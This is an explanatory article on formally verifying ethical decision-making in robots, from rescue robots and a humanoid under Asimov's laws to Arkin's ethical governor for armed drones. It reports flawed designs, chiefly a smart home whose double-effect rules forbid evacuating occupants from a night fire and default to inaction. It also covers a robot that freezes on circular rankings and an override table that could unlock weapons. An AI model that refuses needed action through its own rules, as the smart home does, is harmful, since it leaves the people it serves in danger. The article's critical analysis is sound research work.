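1. It simulates every available action and predicts the outcome for each person and for the robot.
2. It gives each outcome a severity. The original proposal suggested 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole.
3. It keeps only the actions with the lowest total severity for people.
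4. From those, it keeps only the actions with the lowest total severity for the robot.

The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. If walking on would let the person fall (10) and blocking the way would cause a collision (4), the robot blocks the way.

In the original experiments, small robots played the people. When one person was in danger, the rescuer saved them every time. With two people in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, so it saved neither in about 42%. The RAIR Lab cites this robot as having dithered.

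The 2015 check used a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. The researchers proved that the robot always reaches its goal, but they could not prove that nobody falls, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person. They did prove that if the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, that person never falls.

They also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In this model, the first person never falls and the second falls with probability 0.71875. These figures are exact for the grid but differ greatly from the results of the physical experiments. On the grid, the robot can reach any square in one move, and it always goes first to a far corner, which leaves the hole between the robot and the second person.

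The researchers then checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations for all four. Using AJPF, they confirmed that the engine selects an action that puts a person in the hole only if all the other actions do too. They also confirmed that it selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every other action puts the robot or a person in the hole, or involves a person in a collision.

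The check shows that the engine follows the intended priorities, but those priorities are questionable. The robot would destroy itself to spare someone a light bump, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express exceptions for such cases. Adding up severities can also give the wrong result. With the original proposal's scores, three people in collisions (12) count as worse than one person in the hole (10). The check could not reveal this because none of its actions involved more than one collision for people. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless move that leaves only bad options.

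### A humanoid under Asimov's laws

The 2015 check covered a Java reconstruction of the engine, while the robot ran on Python. In a 2019 article, *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues brought the verified program closer to the one the robot runs. They wrote the ethical decision module as a belief-desire-intention agent in Python and built software that automatically translates it into a form AJPF can check.

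The robot is a NAO, a small humanoid, and a second NAO plays the person. About once a second, the first robot simulates the tasks that its ordinary controller suggests. If all of them would let the person get too close to danger, a planner adds three more, each of which sends the robot to a point on the person's predicted path to block the way. The ethical module then selects a task, and a recorder logs the beliefs, scores and rules behind the choice so that people can examine them later.

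Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's laws as the ethical code because they are simple and familiar, not because they thought them adequate. The module compares two tasks in this order:

1. Which keeps the person farther from danger?
2. If they are equal on that, which brings the robot closer to the place a human has ordered it to go?
3. If they are still equal, which keeps the robot farther from danger?
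4. If there is still no difference, which has the shorter walk (if the person is close to danger) or the longer wait before the person arrives (if not)?

In most of the trials, any task that keeps the person at least 1.5 metres from danger is good enough, so the module treats two such tasks as equal and goes on to the next question.

The trials took place in a 3-by-2.5-metre arena with two objects, A and B. The researchers designated A as dangerous. The robot walked at about 4 centimetres a second and the "person" at about 2.

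| Trial | Person | Robot's goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | A, with no order | The robot goes to B instead. |
| Obedience | Stands still | A, on the person's order | The robot goes to A. |
| Rescue | Walks towards A | B, with no order | The robot intercepts the person, then goes to B. |
| Rescue despite an order | Walks towards A | A, on the person's order | The robot intercepts the person, then goes to A. |
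| Rescue with the rules about walking and waiting | Walks towards A | B, with no order | The robot intercepts the person closer to A, then goes to B. |

The first four trials ran without the rules about walking and waiting. The article describes one run of each trial, which it calls representative of several. In the first two rescues, the simulation misjudged walking times and the robot arrived from the side instead of meeting the person head-on. It still succeeded, because it kept replanning. In the last trial, the robot chose a later interception point, which gave it more time to get into position. It stopped the person more cleanly, but the person got nearer to the danger.

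### Every ranking of two or three tasks

For the formal check, the researchers replaced the simulator with an environment that supplies every possible result. Under each of the three laws, task 1 may be better than, worse than or equal to task 2. If the laws are independent, two tasks give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Three tasks make three pairs to compare, which gives 27³ = 19,683 combinations, and the rules about walking and waiting add more.

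They checked one property for each law:

- The module never selects a task that is worse for the person than the alternative.
- If it selects the less obedient task, the alternative is worse for the person.
- If it selects the task that is more dangerous for the robot, the alternative is less obedient or worse for the person.

| Number of tasks | Assumption about the rankings | States | Time per property |
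|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None needed | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | None | Not completed | Stopped after a week |
| Three | No circular rankings | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Adding a third task multiplied the running time by more than 5,000, even after the researchers excluded circular rankings, in which task 1 ranks above task 2, task 2 above task 3, and task 3 above task 1. Excluding these rankings is reasonable because distances can't produce them, and Bremner and colleagues give an informal proof that their comparisons never do. They also suggest a monitor that would warn if the robot left the conditions under which they verified it.

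Circular rankings also had to be excluded to prove that the module always selects some task. When the researchers first attempted the proof, AJPF quickly returned a counterexample. In a circular ranking no task is best, so the module selects nothing and the robot freezes. With circular rankings excluded, the proof succeeded after about three days.

In the rescue trials, however, the robot chose among five tasks: going to A, going to B, and going to each of three interception points. Bremner and colleagues argue that checking three tasks is enough because the planner adds three, but in their logs the module compares all five. A short deductive proof, which the model checker did not supply, could probably cover any number of tasks, since the module always compares them in pairs.

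### What the proof takes as given

For both robots, model checking showed that the agent chooses the least bad option available, given the labels or rankings it receives. Dennis and Fisher (2018) found in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that other ethical reasoners also rely on simple or ready-made sources for such information.

The humanoid's rankings come from Python functions that compare distances, and AJPF treats these functions as a black box. The 2019 article describes a task as better if it keeps the person farther from danger, but its printed formula for the comparison reverses the inequality. If the robot's code had the same error, the proofs would still have succeeded, and the robot would have let the person walk into danger. The first rescue trial would have revealed the error within minutes.

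Neither the proof nor the trials tested some other assumptions. The simulator assumes that a person walks in a straight line towards an object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops if the robot comes within half a metre. A real person might step around the robot. The trials could not test this, because the "person" was a robot programmed to stop. They also did not test the robot's own sensors, because four cameras tracked reflective markers on both robots and the objects.

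The options the agent is given matter just as much. If the aircraft's planner misses an empty field, the agent will land on the road even though the proof is correct. Bremner and colleagues say their method of choosing interception points is unlikely to find the best solution even in their simple arena.

They describe their humanoid as, to their knowledge, the first formally verified ethical robot, and add in a footnote that this was in a simple laboratory scenario. They also acknowledge that AJPF is slow because it runs real programs. Here it ran a translation of the Python code, so the checking was slow and still did not verify the code that controlled the robot. For full assurance, they recommend building a model checker that works directly on Python.

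### Obligations in learned policies

People wrote the rankings for the aircraft and the humanoid. In reinforcement learning, a robot instead learns from rewards which action to take in each state. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build on earlier work in which their group used model checking to find out what such a robot is obliged to do. The method has four steps:

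1. Describe the robot's world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and a reward for reaching it.
2. Find the optimal policy, meaning the choice of action in each state that gives the highest expected reward over time.
3. Fix that policy, so that only chance determines what happens next.
4. Use a probabilistic model checker to test a statement such as "with probability at least 0.5, the robot reaches its goal and avoids the pit".

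If the statement is true under the optimal policy, the robot ought to see to it that the statement is true. The underlying logic is probabilistic and related to the "see to it that" logic in the hospital example.

This definition makes obligations depend entirely on rewards. Suppose a home-care robot gets more reward for reaching the kitchen quickly, and the quickest route goes through someone's bedroom. Under the optimal policy the robot takes that route, so by this definition it ought to. The check is therefore most useful for testing the reward, because if the calculated obligations look wrong, the designers have rewarded the wrong thing.

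Makarova and Abbas respond by separating the robot's mission from the norms it must respect. The reward describes the mission, such as helping someone wash, eat breakfast and take medication without wasting time. A logical formula describes the norm, for example that the robot stays out of the bedroom with at least a certain probability. Their algorithm improves the policy step by step while keeping it within the norm. They prove that it reaches a local optimum, so a better policy that also respects the norm may exist. They tested it on small sample problems. The guarantee depends on the model's transition probabilities, so if people leave bedroom doors open more often than the model assumes, the robot may enter the bedroom more often than the norm allows.

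Farrell and colleagues, whose 2026 report grew out of a 2024 workshop that Dennis and Fisher attended, still regard the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem. Several projects in their report combine methods. In one, researchers used formal verification, simulation tests and other techniques to examine how a robot hands over a table leg while assembling a table with a person. Another team studied a robotic arm for capturing space debris. They wrote 20 requirements, checked a model of the system against them, and then ran monitors on the arm in simulation and on a physical test rig. The monitors detected faults that the team had deliberately introduced. The physical tests also showed that the hardware could not meet some requirements that the arm had seemed to meet in simulation.

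## A smart home that refused to evacuate

Model checking showed that the aircraft and the humanoid follow their ethical rules, but not that the rules give good results. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home whose rules led to a terrible result. If a fire breaks out at night, the home should turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave. Its ethical reasoner worked as specified but forbade this plan.

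The home ran on Juno, a system that Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built so that a model checker could examine it (*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, 2021). Juno is a new version of HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel described in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017). HERA can evaluate the same action under several ethical theories. A designer lists the possible actions and their consequences, gives each a number for how good or bad it is (its utility), and records what the agent intends. The designer also writes "mechanisms", formulas for when each consequence occurs.

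### The principle of double effect in five conditions

Dennis and Fisher gave the home the principle of double effect, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had automated for trolley problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the principle sometimes permits an agent to cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but not as a means to the same end. In the usual example, the principle can permit a bomber pilot to attack a military target while foreseeing that civilians will die, but not to kill the same number of civilians in order to demoralise the enemy.

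In HERA, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions. Here u is utility, a is the action, and c and d are consequences.

| Condition | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The action itself is good or neutral. | u(a) ≥ 0 |
| Intention | The agent intends no bad consequence. | u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended c |
| Aim | The agent intends at least one good consequence. | u(c) > 0 for some intended c |
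| Means | No bad consequence causes a good one. | Never: c causes d, u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0 |
| Balance | The consequences are good overall. | The utilities add up to more than 0 |

"Causes" is defined here by the but-for test. One thing causes another if both are true and the second would be false if the first were false. To apply the test, the reasoner sets the supposed cause to "false", ignores the mechanism that normally determines it, and uses the remaining mechanisms to work out what else would change.

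### Working through the fire

The simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print has four mechanisms:

- The lights are on if the home turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or there is no danger in the house.

Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses resources, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The model includes no other utilities, so everything else presumably counts as 0.

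The model also needs a mechanism that it leaves out. "Danger in the house" is on the list of consequences, but nothing connects it to the fire. Dennis included the connection in her 2023 talk: if there is a fire, there is danger. Without it, a reasoner that took "danger" to be false would conclude that people are safe in a burning house and have no reason to leave. With it, the home has these options at night:

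| What the home does | Do people leave? | Are they safe? | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | 0 |
| Turns on the lights | No | No | −1 |
| Attempts an evacuation in the dark | No | No | 0 |
| Turns on the lights and attempts an evacuation | Yes | Yes | −1 + 10 = 9 |

Only the last option saves anyone, and it easily meets the balance condition, but the reasoner forbids it for using a bad means to a good end. If the lights were off, people could not see, so they would not leave and would not be safe. Under the but-for test, the lights being on therefore causes people to be safe, and it counts as a bad means because it has negative utility.

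The plan would fail whatever the sizes of the numbers, even if safety were worth a million points and the lights subtracted only a thousandth of a point. The two other actions fail the balance condition because neither scores above 0. When no action is permissible, Juno does nothing by default, so the home would leave its occupants in the fire.

In daylight, people can see without the lights, so this problem disappears. A fire drill at noon would not have revealed it.

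The but-for test gives another odd result if the home turns on two lamps, each bright enough to see by. If either were off, people could still see by the other, so neither counts as a cause of their safety. As long as the home doesn't intend the lamps to be on for their own sake, the means condition would let it evacuate people with two lamps but not with one. Lindner and colleagues note that more elaborate definitions of causation exist, including ones in which several facts together can be a cause.

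### Moving the cost of the lights

Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to the means condition alone, but the plan also fails two other conditions in their printed model. The model lists the lights being on, which has a utility of −1, as an intended consequence of turning them on, so the plan breaches the intention condition. The only other intended consequence is that people leave the house, which has no listed utility, so the plan also has no good aim.

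The example went unpublished until 2024, partly because the 2021 paper's authors could not agree on how to resolve it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights themselves would then have a utility of 0, and a new consequence, "electricity consumed", would have a utility of −1.

Electricity use is a side effect rather than a means, because if someone could set "electricity consumed" to "false" and leave everything else unchanged, the lights would still be on and people would still get out.

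| Condition | Lights and evacuation, as printed | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Met | Met |
| Intention | Failed: the lights being on is intended and bad | Met, if a utility of 0 is acceptable |
| Aim | Failed: nothing intended is good | Failed, unless the designer lists safety as intended |
| Means | Failed: the lights cause safety | Met |
| Balance | Met: 9 | Met: 9 |

The repair works only if an intended consequence can have a utility of 0. The text of the 2024 paper requires a utility of at least 0, but its formula requires a utility greater than 0. Under the formula, lights with a utility of 0 would still block the evacuation. The formula is probably a misprint, because Lindner and colleagues allow 0, as does *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018).

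Juno already had a method that could fix the aim condition. Dennis and colleagues found that users had trouble specifying the goal of each action, so they had Juno infer the goals for their Kantian reasoner. A consequence counts as an action's goal if the action causes it and it is on a system-wide list of goals. If safety is the only goal on that list, the home intends safety but not the lights. The lights would still be a bad means, so this method would not replace the repair.

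There is some reason to think the repair is principled, and not just an adjustment to make the model give the answer its designers wanted. People object to the electricity bill or the pollution rather than to the lamp being on, and neither of those harms helps anyone find the door. The idea also predates the fire scenario, since an example in the 2021 paper had already assigned the cost to "electricity consumed".

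However, a real lamp needs electricity, so a designer could reasonably write that the lights are on only if the home consumes electricity. Electricity use would then be a cause of people's safety, and the reasoner would forbid the evacuation again. The verdict therefore depends on which way round the designer writes the mechanism.

The same move can also permit things that the principle is supposed to forbid. Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot that lies to Mr Smith, telling him it will be sent to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. HERA forbids the lie under double effect, because his false belief is bad (−1) and is the means to his health (+5). But the lie would be permissible if a designer set the false belief to 0 and added a further consequence, "Mr Smith is wronged", at −1.

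It is hard to say when a harm is a side effect of the means and when it is part of the means. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution. It also describes research by Joshua Knobe suggesting that people are more likely to call a bad result intentional if they disapprove of it. Designers who already want the house to evacuate may therefore find it natural to call the electricity a side effect.

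A better repair would probably change the means condition. The traditional doctrine is about grave harms, such as killing a person, and plausible versions of it allow a surgeon to amputate a limb to save a life. HERA's version forbids using any consequence with a utility below 0 as a means, however trivial. A threshold would lift this ban for a few minutes of electricity and keep it for deaths, though someone would have to set the threshold.

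Changing the utility of the lights might not be enough, because leaving the house also has a utility of −1 in Dennis's 2023 version of the model. Leaving is the means to safety, so the plan would fail again for the same reason. The 2021 case study avoids this by setting the utility of leaving to 0 whenever there is a fire.

### Why approval is not enough

Some people think a written ethical code makes verification unnecessary, because stakeholders (the people who will use the system or be affected by it) can read the rules and priorities and confirm that these match their values. If they sign off, the system is supposedly "correct by construction".

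Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample. Each part of the model looks reasonable by itself. Lights do use resources, people do need to see in order to leave, and the rule against doing harm as a means to good sounds right. The problem appears only when someone works out what these parts imply together. Dennis and Fisher missed it themselves because they had not fully grasped the principle's conditions, even though they had far more practice at this than most householders. Their example shows that approval does not guarantee correctness, though one example can't show how common such mistakes are.

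Research on another kind of ethical rule gives some idea of how much people overlook. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) reports on a tool that found 20 conflicts and eight redundancies in social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules that people had already carefully reviewed by hand. The conflicts arise only in particular situations. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a paper about the same tool, points out that the lawyers and ethicists who help write such rules may lack technical expertise and may have different priorities.

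A search for conflicts would not have caught the smart-home error, though, because the home's rules were consistent. Dennis and Fisher's two kinds of check give different results. The home passes the implementation check because its reasoner permits an action only if all five conditions hold. It fails the scenario check "if there is a fire, the home evacuates, whether it is day or night".

Scenario checks still need stakeholders' approval, because people have to say what the right verdict is. But stakeholders approve verdicts on specific scenarios instead of the formal rules that produce them. This is easier because anyone can say whether a smart home should evacuate its residents during a fire, while most people can't predict what five conditions and a set of causal formulas will imply.

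The wording of a scenario property also needs care. In 2021, Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever Juno believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The proof covered every combination and sequence of contexts in the case study for a utilitarian agent and a Kantian one, but they did not prove the property for double effect. Because the property requires only an attempt, a home that told people to leave in the dark would satisfy it even if nobody got out. A home that evacuated its occupants every evening would also satisfy it. The Kantian reasoner could order needless evacuations because it only vetoes actions. On a quiet evening, it would be as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions that the Kantian one allowed.

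### When there is no agreed answer

A scenario check needs a right answer to check against, and some moral questions have no agreed one. Dennis and Fisher point out that people disagree about many trolley problems and that small changes in the wording can change their judgements. HERA's authors responded by including several theories. Bentzen and colleagues give a domestic example in which a mother has not yet wrapped her Christmas presents. Video games are bad for her child but would keep the child quiet. The three theories recommend different actions:

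- Utilitarianism: turn on the game. The mother will watch her favourite programme, which has a higher utility than wrapping presents.
- Kantian ethics: turn on the game and remind her about the presents. The child then benefits too, so the home isn't using the child merely as a means.
- Double effect: do nothing, because the other options use something bad for the child to achieve something good.

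Lindner and colleagues argue that a robot can use such disagreement as a reason to hesitate and ask people what they think. They also suggest that more people are likely to accept a plan if several theories permit it. This is plausible, but a verdict still needs to be checked even when the theories agree. In another of their examples, a boat will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard, which would save the other three passengers. Utilitarianism, double effect and a principle based on Pareto dominance all permit it. Double effect does so because the man would drown anyway, so throwing him overboard does not cause his death under the but-for test. Many people would surely want to discuss that verdict before giving it to a robot.

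*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) describes another proposal, the "ethical Turing test" advocated by Anderson and colleagues. An ethicist and the machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's.

This would catch a reasoner whose judgements are generally strange, but a high score can hide one disastrous error. If an ethicist gave the smart home a hundred ordinary household decisions and one fire at night, it could match 100 of the 101 answers and still leave its occupants in the fire. The result also depends on the ethicist, since a utilitarian and a Kantian would mark the video-game case differently.

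*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that the field tends to use dilemmas for validation because careful experiments are expensive. Dilemmas help show how theories differ, but an easy case is often better for finding faults because a wrong answer to it is clearly an error.

### Checking a care robot against its experts

Dyoub and Lisi compare a machine with experts in more detail. In their example, a patient refuses medicine, and a care robot must decide whether to accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. The robot uses the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition to estimate the risk of harm.

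Dyoub and Lisi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the illness is severe" can be partly true, perhaps to degree 0.9. Each rule also has a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the experts believe it. The degree of a rule's conclusion is the lowest degree among its conditions multiplied by the certainty factor. They turn the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for statements and bars stand for the rules that connect them. A program can then trace which statements lead to which.

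The verification checked the structure of the rules for gaps, contradictions, loops and redundancies, and found none. The validation compared the rules with a "referent", a set of rules and expected results that experts supply. The comparison showed that the robot ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. It would accept a refusal whenever the immediate risk was low, but the experts wanted it to try again later if the long-term consequences were medium or high.

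Dyoub and Lisi added the missing parts and then tried two cases:

| Degrees of truth supplied | What the experts expect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness 0.9, bad mental condition 0.8 | High risk, above 0.7 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, passes |
| Moderate illness 0.9, good mental condition 0.8, medium long-term consequences 0.8 | Try again later, above 0.7 | 0.64, fails |

They conclude that the model still contains errors, but the second case was bound to fail because it uses two rules in a row, each with a certainty factor of 0.8. Even if every input were completely true, the result would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is below 0.7. The paper's figure of 0.64 is the result of the first rule only, and by its formula the second rule should reduce this to 0.512.

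These certainty factors are the same as those in the experts' referent, so the experts' rules cannot produce the result they expected. The mistake could be in the rules or in the expected result. As with the smart home, people accepted rules and a verdict that were inconsistent, and nobody noticed until someone did the calculation. The method still depends on what the experts remember to include. If they had also forgotten the long-term consequences, the original rules would have seemed complete.

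### When the values change

A home may keep the same reasoner for years while its occupants change their minds about things like how long children should play video games. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers cannot fully specify and validate such preferences in advance, because people's preferences differ, conflict and change over time. It uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between "hard" ethics, the fixed limits set by law, regulation and safety requirements, and "soft" ethics, the choices that remain within those limits. For example, a monitoring drone must always obey aviation rules, but how much it may disturb wildlife could depend on the season and local opinion. Autili and colleagues want systems to revise soft preferences as they run without ever crossing the hard limits.

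HERA illustrates why the limits should not be open to revision. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that learns values from praise and punishment. It starts out unsure whether baking a cake is good and whether killing three people is. After it sees someone praised for baking a cake and someone punished for killing, its utilitarian reasoner still gives killing a 20% chance of being permissible.

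The smart home shows that the two kinds of ethics are hard to separate. Saving electricity is clearly a soft preference, yet a one-point penalty on the lights stopped the home from evacuating people in a fire. The whole system therefore needs checking again after every change, however minor it looks, even if the user has left the safety rules alone.

Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values should re-verify itself against standard scenarios and alert people if the new preferences seem to conflict with ordinary ethics. A counterexample such as "fire, at night, no evacuation" would show users the effect of their new preferences. Dennis and colleagues also ask whose values such a system captures and who gets left out when designers consult stakeholders.

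The timing of a change can also matter. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a healthcare system that is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when the patient changes their consent to allow only partial tracking. Continuing would violate the new consent, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient, so the controller gets stuck. The designers found this conflict by running a tool on the rules before building the system. In a home where users can change the rules themselves, the old settings would have to stay in force until the new ones passed the check.

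## Rule-checking designs for armed robots

The main rules for an armed robot already exist in the laws of war. Two American research groups have designed software to keep military robots within those laws. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, placed a final check between a robot's decision to attack and its weapons. A group at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, represents each mission as a diagram small enough for people to inspect before launch.

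### Five questions before a weapon fires

Arkin proposed his project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. He published the design in 2007. Its central part is the "ethical governor", named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The governor permits or blocks each lethal action that the rest of the robot proposes.

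The governor's ethical code consists of two kinds of constraint. Forbidding constraints describe situations in which the robot may not fire, and most come from the laws of war. Obligating constraints describe situations in which the robot must fire, and they come from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops on a particular mission when to use force. Each constraint has an English explanation and a formula. For example, the formula for protecting cultural property is true if the robot has identified its target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

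The robot may fire only if the answer to all five of these questions is yes:

1. Does the robot have authority to use lethal force, is there a military need, and has a person accepted responsibility?
2. Is the robot certain enough about what the target is?
3. Are all the forbidding constraints false?
4. Is at least one obligating constraint true?
5. Is there a way to attack that keeps civilian harm within the limit for this target?

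If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot holds its fire and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan explain the fourth question in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009). They think permission alone is not enough for killing, and they want every shot to follow from a human order so that somebody is responsible for it. This is stricter than the rule for hospital robots, which required only a proof that an action was permissible.

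The third question is more lenient than the hospital rule because the governor only has to find no violation, rather than prove that an attack is lawful. If a cemetery is missing from the robot's map, the formula about landmarks is presumably false, so the governor does not block bombing it. The governor therefore blocks an attack when evidence about the target is missing, but not when evidence about the surroundings is.

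### How much civilian harm is too much

For the fifth question, a person rates the target's military importance from 1 to 5. The prototype then used this table, whose values Arkin's group called purely hypothetical:

| Importance of target | No civilian harm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
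| 3 or 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would do the least damage without breaking a forbidding constraint. If even the best position would do too much harm, it tries the next weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot may not attack.

The group demonstrated this on a simulated drone. In the first scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The scenario was based on the US military's decision in 2006 not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

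In the second scenario, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The target had an importance of 2, so the prototype counted those possible deaths as "low" harm and allowed the attack.

The drone was also carrying Hellfire missiles. In the prototype's made-up figures, a missile could hurt civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb, so a missile might have spared the taxi. But the governor tries a less effective weapon only if the harm from the first is unacceptable, and it had already found the bomb acceptable. One could defend this choice, since the missile had only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy and the bomb had 90%. Still, someone who read only the English descriptions could easily miss that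 the governor minimises harm for each weapon separately, not across all of them.

An estimate of harm can also turn out to be wrong. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the robot should then become less likely to use the weapon again in similar circumstances. The design does this with a number called "guilt", which rises after each such mistake and eventually disables the weapons. Since guilt can only remove options, a proof that the robot never fires in certain situations would remain valid as the number changed. Arkin kept machine learning out of the military design because he feared that a robot that learned in the field might start to generalise about whom to attack.

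### The operator's override

Before a mission, a program called the responsibility advisor shows the operator each obligation in plain English, with related cases from the news. The operator must accept the obligations one by one, review any prohibitions that have changed since training, and type their name to take responsibility. In a feasibility test, an experimenter posed as a new user, and the advisor displayed the right rules for two missions. This showed that the screens worked, but later experiments would have to test whether they make real operators more careful.

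One person can also override the governor to stop an attack, without giving an explanation. To make the robot fire after the governor has blocked it, Arkin and colleagues require codes from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. They add that it may be wise to leave out this second option, so that the system can err only by not firing.

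In the published design, both kinds of override reverse whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's verdict | Override off | Override on |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Cannot fire | Can fire |
| Fire | Can fire | Cannot fire |

This is risky because the governor keeps re-evaluating the situation. Suppose it approves an attack on a convoy, and the operator, suspecting a wedding party, turns on the override to block the attack. The convoy then drives past a hospital, and the governor changes its verdict to "do not fire". The override is still on, so according to the table the weapons unlock. The requirement for two codes should prevent this, but the table leaves it out. A switch that always blocks firing would be safer.

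A model checker could find this kind of error quickly. The prototype's constraints are in propositional logic, so a computer could also test the third and fourth questions on every combination of facts. Arkin's group reported demonstrations in simulation but no formal verification of the governor's code and no proof that its constraints were consistent or captured the law. They describe the work as "proof of concept only" and leave rigorous verification and validation to anyone who fields such a system. In a later chapter for UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office (2017), Arkin called formal verification "crucial" for ethical robots and cited work by Dennis and Fisher's team.

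### Missions that people can inspect before launch

The naval group did more of its checking in advance. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (2022), Brutzman, Blais and colleagues organise a robot's software like a ship's crew. The lowest level carries out simple commands, such as "left rudder 30 degrees". The middle level handles scripted tasks, such as searching an area. The top level commands the mission, and most of the ethical control happens there.

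At the top level, a mission is a finite flow graph. Each step is a goal with three possible exits:

- Success: the robot achieved the goal.
- Failure: the robot can no longer achieve it.
- Constraint: the robot recognises that continuing would soon break an ethical rule.

The third exit is separate because it often needs a different response. A robot that fails to find something might go home, while one that is about to break a rule might have to stop and consult a human commander.

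In *Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases*, Brutzman and McGhee (2019) give an example of a life-saving mission. An unmanned aircraft or boat launches and goes to the sailor's best known location. If the position is uncertain, it searches for the sailor and marks the spot. The vehicle waits for pickup at the end of a successful mission, or halts and awaits further orders after an unexpected problem.

A graph like this has few enough paths for people to examine them all. Suppose a mission has five consecutive steps, and any failure or constraint exit ends it. It has only 11 possible runs, because it can end early in two ways at each step or succeed at all five. Even if every exit led to a different next step, five steps would give at most 3⁵ = 243 runs. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS AUV Workbench* describes checking every run as exhaustive testing by human operators before the mission. Loops would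 make the number of runs unlimited, so the group once restricted them, but it now allows loops with a time limit.

The group also wanted software to check the missions. It first tried the programming language Prolog but rejected it as potentially undecidable. It now describes missions in OWL, a language for categories and relations. The description lists the goals each vehicle can carry out and the constraints it can recognise. A reasoner can then check that the vehicles can achieve the goals, that no possible run breaks a constraint, and that at least one run might succeed.

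Two features of OWL make it awkward for finding mistakes. First, it treats any description as possibly incomplete. If every step needs a failure exit and someone forgets to write one, the reasoner may infer that an unnamed exit exists instead of reporting an error. Second, OWL allows one thing to have two names. If a mission permits only one vehicle in a zone and the plan sends two, the reasoner may infer that they are the same vehicle. Brutzman and colleagues are therefore exploring a different language for the checks.

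The proofs also rest on many assumptions. The graph does not define success, failure or an imminent breach, so developers must describe these conditions separately in text and diagrams. If the mission file lists recognising hospital ships among a drone's capabilities, the reasoner treats this as true. The proof then shows that the drone will respond correctly if it recognises a hospital ship, but not that it will recognise one.

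The practical evidence is mostly about running missions. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2020), a report for the arms maker Raytheon, Brutzman, Blais and Wu apply the method to four increasingly difficult naval scenarios. The group has also built simulators and conducted sea trials with two autonomous underwater vehicles, Phoenix and Aries. According to UNODA, tests of an undersea search confirmed that a vehicle could stay out of forbidden areas and still complete its mission. This is encouraging for a rule about coordinates, which a vehicle can compare directly with its own position, but recognising a surrender is much harder.

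### Arkin's humanitarian argument

Arkin thinks these machines could save civilian lives. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he writes that he does not expect robots to be perfectly ethical in battle, but is convinced that they can behave more ethically than human soldiers. He gives six reasons:

- A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure about a target.
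- Robots may eventually have better sensors than people.
- They need not have emotions, such as fear and anger, that cloud judgement.
- They can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin says this probably contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
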